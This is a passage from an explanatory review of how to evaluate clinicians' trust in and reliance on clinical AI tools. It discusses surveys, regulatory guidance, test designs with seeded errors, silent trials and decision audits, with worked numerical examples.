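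Eleven studies in the review reported that clinicians' trust was well matched to the AI's competence, but only six measured that match. At least five must have inferred it from something else, and the review lists higher diagnostic accuracy among this group's results. Accuracy also rises when clinicians blindly follow an AI that is more accurate than they are, so higher accuracy is poor evidence that they trusted the AI only when it was right.

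Strong and colleagues counted 121 of the 140 studies (86%) as positive, but a study could count as positive because users accepted the tool. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions, six measured whether decisions changed or were safe, and four measured what happened to patients.

### What to ask clinicians and what to test

Surveys work best for questions that clinicians can answer better than anyone else, such as whether they would be willing to use a tool, what annoys them about it and why they would refuse it. Intensive care doctors gave more weight to randomised trials than to observational evidence, which a log of doses could not have shown. Asking clinicians is also the most likely way for a hospital to find out about work that measures of speed can miss. Strong and colleagues describe several examples, including checking the AI's output, dealing with false positives and explaining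 the system's behaviour to colleagues or patients.

Asking is also the only way to test some knowledge. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) gives the example of a device that nobody should use in an oxygen-rich environment. Watching a nurse use the device in an ordinary room would not show whether the nurse knows this. Similarly, an evaluator could ask a radiologist which kinds of scan an AI was never trained on. This question has a right answer, unlike a question about how much the radiologist trusts the AI.

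The FDA guidance also describes how interviews and observation can produce different results. A user may make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints. More often, a user makes no serious errors but points out something confusing that could have caused one. Interviews are therefore useful for finding faults in a design but are a poor way to count a user's mistakes.

| What the evaluator wants to know | What a survey can contribute | What else the evaluator needs |
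|---|---|---|
| Will clinicians use the tool? | Stated willingness and reasons for refusing | Records of use after launch |
| Does it fit their work? | Reports of extra steps, false alarms and confusing screens | Timings, if speed matters |
| Do they catch its errors? | Whether they think they would | Decisions on cases where the advice is known to be wrong |
| How far does it change decisions? | Whether they noticed any influence | Decisions with and without the advice |
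| Do its explanations help? | Whether the explanations seem clear and credible | Decisions on right and wrong advice, with and without explanations |

Explanations are a particular problem because they can persuade people without helping them. Of the 53 studies in the review that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported benefits such as better accuracy or easier interpretation. In 22, the format mattered, and some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance, so at least seven studies reported both kinds of result. Nagendran and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on non-medical problems in which both good and poor explanations made people follow an AI more. They also cite a study of a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately bad recommendations. A participant in either study could sincerely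 have called the explanations helpful.

### Misreading low and high trust scores

A low trust score is weak evidence that staff will catch an AI's mistakes. Clinicians who distrust the advice may have a reason to check it but still lack the time or skill. The score may also reflect only one kind of error. FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support software describes how automation bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice, but also to do nothing because the software did not prompt them. A radiologist who is tired of false alerts may rate the tool poorly and still be reassured when it doesn't flag a scan. Asking how much radiologists trust the alerts would not detect that reliance.

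High trust scores are just as easy to misread. Suppose a group of specialists and an AI disagree about 100 patients, and the specialists are right about 60 of them and the AI about the other 40. The specialists switch to the AI's answer 30% of the time, regardless of who is right, so they correct 12 mistakes and introduce 18. The manufacturer then redesigns the screen, which raises trust scores and increases the switch rate to 50%. The specialists now correct 20 mistakes and introduce 30. Judged by the survey alone, the redesign would look like a success, but the tool's net harm has grown from six extra mistakes to ten.

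The same rise in trust would have helped patients if the AI had been more accurate. The trust score would be the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs to know who was right when the clinician and the AI disagreed.

### What guidelines and regulators require

DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline published in 2022, covers small, early evaluations of clinical AI tools in live care. Researchers who follow it should report how far users agreed with the AI, when and why they departed from its recommendations and, where applicable, when they changed their minds because of it. Researchers must observe users' behaviour to report this, but the evaluation doesn't have to include cases where the AI gives wrong advice. It could therefore report high agreement without showing what users do when the AI errs.

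Under CONSORT-AI, the 2020 reporting guideline for randomised trials of AI, researchers should explain how the AI's output contributed to decisions and report any analysis of its errors, but they need not measure reliance. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the study of mostly nurses, drew on CONSORT-AI's principles but did not collect participants' answers without AI advice.

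FDA's guidance on human factors, the study of how people use devices, calls most strongly for observation. Under the guidance, manufacturers should observe how users perform critical tasks, which are those that could seriously harm someone if done wrong or skipped. They should not rely only on participants' opinions, and interviews cannot replace observation. Users should not think aloud during the final test, because people do not normally work that way. The test also should not come straight after training, because people forget what they have learned.

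The FDA revised this guidance in August 2026. The consultancy Research Collective lists the main changes as new definitions and new directions on documentation. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the expectations for testing did not fundamentally change.

The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer could follow much of it without learning whether clinicians catch the AI's errors. To find out, the manufacturer would have to treat checking the AI's advice as a critical task and include wrong advice in the test. The 2016 text partly supports this, since under it manufacturers should consider rare situations where a user's error could cause serious harm.

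Manufacturers do not always have to submit new test results when they change a tool. In the recorded public briefing *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff discussed software that detects lesions in the digestive tract. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm but leaves the screen and instructions unchanged, the human factors part of its submission needs only a conclusion and a short summary. This saves work on a change that may make no difference to users, but a new algorithm can make different mistakes, and doctors who have learned to spot the old ones may miss the new ones.

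Some decision support software is exempt from medical-device law, partly because it is intended to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. FDA requires less evidence of how clinicians behave when they use this software. To support their review, it recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and that the software point out missing patient data. FDA considers software for urgent decisions ineligible for the exemption because clinicians are unlikely to have time for a review. However, developers may need to test usability only "in some cases", so there may be no evidence that clinicians review the basis for an exempt tool's recommendations.

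Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. When the Act passed in 2024, this category included many AI medical devices. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or override its output and remain aware of automation bias, but the Article does not prescribe a test of whether they resist wrong advice. A survey could show that clinicians are aware of automation bias, but they may still be misled, as the physicians in Pakistan were by a chatbot's errors despite their training.

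### Collecting ratings and decisions on the same case

Strong and colleagues recommend that evaluations combine trust ratings, observed behaviour and a measure of whether people rely on the AI when it is right. An evaluator can collect all three from the same clinician on the same case:

1. The clinician answers the case without AI.
2. The clinician sees the AI's advice, which is right for some cases and contains a seeded error for others.
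3. The clinician gives a final answer.
4. The clinician rates that piece of advice.

The study of nurses came close to this design but left out the first step. It also gave everyone who saw a particular case the same advice, either right or wrong, so the cases with wrong advice may have differed in other ways, such as difficulty. An evaluator can avoid this problem by preparing both right and wrong advice for every case and choosing at random which one each clinician sees. The evaluator can also wait until the end to give feedback on the AI's accuracy, instead of giving it after every case.

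Choudhury and colleagues took care to place the decision before the trust questions, so that participants would not think about trust before deciding. They also had a physician check that the wrong recommendations were wrong in the intended way. Seeded errors need to be believable, because catching an absurd one is little evidence of how clinicians would handle the mistakes a real tool makes.

Suppose a group of clinicians goes through these steps for 100 cases with wrong advice. Their first answers are wrong in 30 cases and their final answers in 50:

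| First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 24 | 70 |
| Wrong | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose clinicians' error rate rises from 30% to 50% after they see wrong advice. Some might have changed their answers on a second look anyway, so the evaluator also has them answer some cases twice without advice. If the error rate on those cases stays at 30%, the wrong advice caused the 20-point rise. This conclusion holds whether the clinicians rated the advice 1 out of 5 or 5 out of 5.

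The ratings then show whether clinicians followed advice they thought poor. Take the 70 cases in which the first answer was right:

| Rating of the wrong advice | Cases | Switched to a wrong answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 out of 5 | 39 | 9 | 23% |
| 3 to 5 out of 5 | 31 | 15 | 48% |

In this invented group, clinicians who rated the advice poorly were about half as likely as the others to be misled by it, so their scepticism gave them some protection. But they still gave up a right answer in nearly a quarter of those cases. The nine switches are examples of a perception-behaviour gap, and an evaluator could ask the clinicians about each one. Some clinicians may have misunderstood the rating scale, while others may have been less sure of their first answer than of the AI's.

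The test also has to include right advice. Suppose right advice lowers clinicians' error rate from 30% to 15%, and wrong advice raises it by 20 points. If the AI gives wrong advice for one patient in ten, the average effect is 0.9 × (−15) + 0.1 × 20 = −11.5 points, so the tool would reduce errors from 30% to 18.5%. If half the advice in the test is wrong, the average over all cases is a rise of 2.5 points, and a useful tool looks harmful. An evaluator should therefore report the effects of right and wrong advice separately, then weight them by the tool's real error rate. This weighting assumes that clinicians would respond the same way if wrong advice were rarer than in the test. They might be less watchful, in which case 20 points would be an underestimate.

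This kind of test can be small. FDA's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If 15 clinicians each saw ten cases with wrong advice, the margin of error on the 20-point effect would be about 11 points, assuming that a tenth of the variation came from lasting differences between clinicians. With only two such cases each, it would be about 18 points, barely small enough to distinguish the effect from zero. Comparing clinicians' ratings with their switches would take more cases, because only some cases produce a low rating.

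### Objections to seeded errors

The most serious objection to deliberately seeding errors in AI advice is that wrong advice about a real patient could harm that patient, which rules out the method in most live care. A radiology department could instead add old scans with known outcomes to the day's work, some with wrong AI marks, and tell radiologists that a scan was old as soon as they have read it. No patient's treatment would depend on these readings, but they would still take time away from current patients. Radiologists would also have to agree to this beforehand, which might make them more alert than usual.

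A silent trial is safer still. The AI runs on current patients, but the clinicians treating them do not see its output. The hospital can compare that output with the patients' eventual diagnoses to learn how often the AI errs there and on which patients. The trial does not show how clinicians respond to the AI's advice, but researchers can use the errors it finds in a later simulation. These should be more believable than made-up errors.

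Simulations are limited because no patient is harmed when a participant is wrong. Nagendran and colleagues also point out that doctors in their experiment could not watch a patient over time and see how a treatment worked. It is unclear which way this biases the results. Doctors may accept advice more readily when no patient is at risk, or they may be more suspicious because they know they are being tested. Comparing answers with and without AI removes some of the bias. If carelessness adds ten percentage points to the error rate in both conditions, the difference between them is unchanged. But if carelessness mainly makes doctors accept whatever the AI recommends, the simulation will exaggerate the effect of wrong advice.

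To make simulated tests realistic, FDA recommends in its 2016 guidance that manufacturers reproduce conditions that could affect how people use a device, such as dim lighting, several alarms at once and other tasks. If simulation is still inadequate, they should test the device in actual use. For an AI tool, time pressure is probably the most important condition to reproduce, because it limits how much checking clinicians can do.

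Records from live care show decisions with real stakes but, as in the teleradiology study, often lack an independent right answer to check them against. Later scans or biopsies can supply the right answer for some patients. But doctors order more of these tests when they suspect a problem, and the AI may have influenced that suspicion.

Hospitals can also audit decisions by having independent clinicians review them. To find over-reliance, they need to review accepted recommendations, because clinicians who over-rely on wrong advice accept it. Reviewing overrides, much as reviewers in the Kenyan study judged unresolved red alerts, can show whether clinicians were right to reject the advice. Suppose a tool makes 2,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Clinicians override 400 recommendations and accept 1,600, including 50 of the wrong ones. Reviewing all 400 overrides would find none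 of those 50, while reviewing 100 randomly chosen acceptances would find about three. Finding 20 would take about 640 reviews. Reviewers should not know what the AI recommended, because it may sway them too.

A hospital that already has logs and a staff survey could learn more by linking each clinician's answers to their logged decisions. The surveys in Kenya and teleradiology were anonymous, so this was not possible. Anonymity probably makes answers more honest, especially when managers are counting unresolved alerts. An outside research group could protect clinicians' anonymity by giving each one a code, matching the records itself, and returning only group results to the hospital. The hospital could then see whether clinicians who say they distrust the tool override it more often, though it would still need an audit to know whether those overrides were correct.
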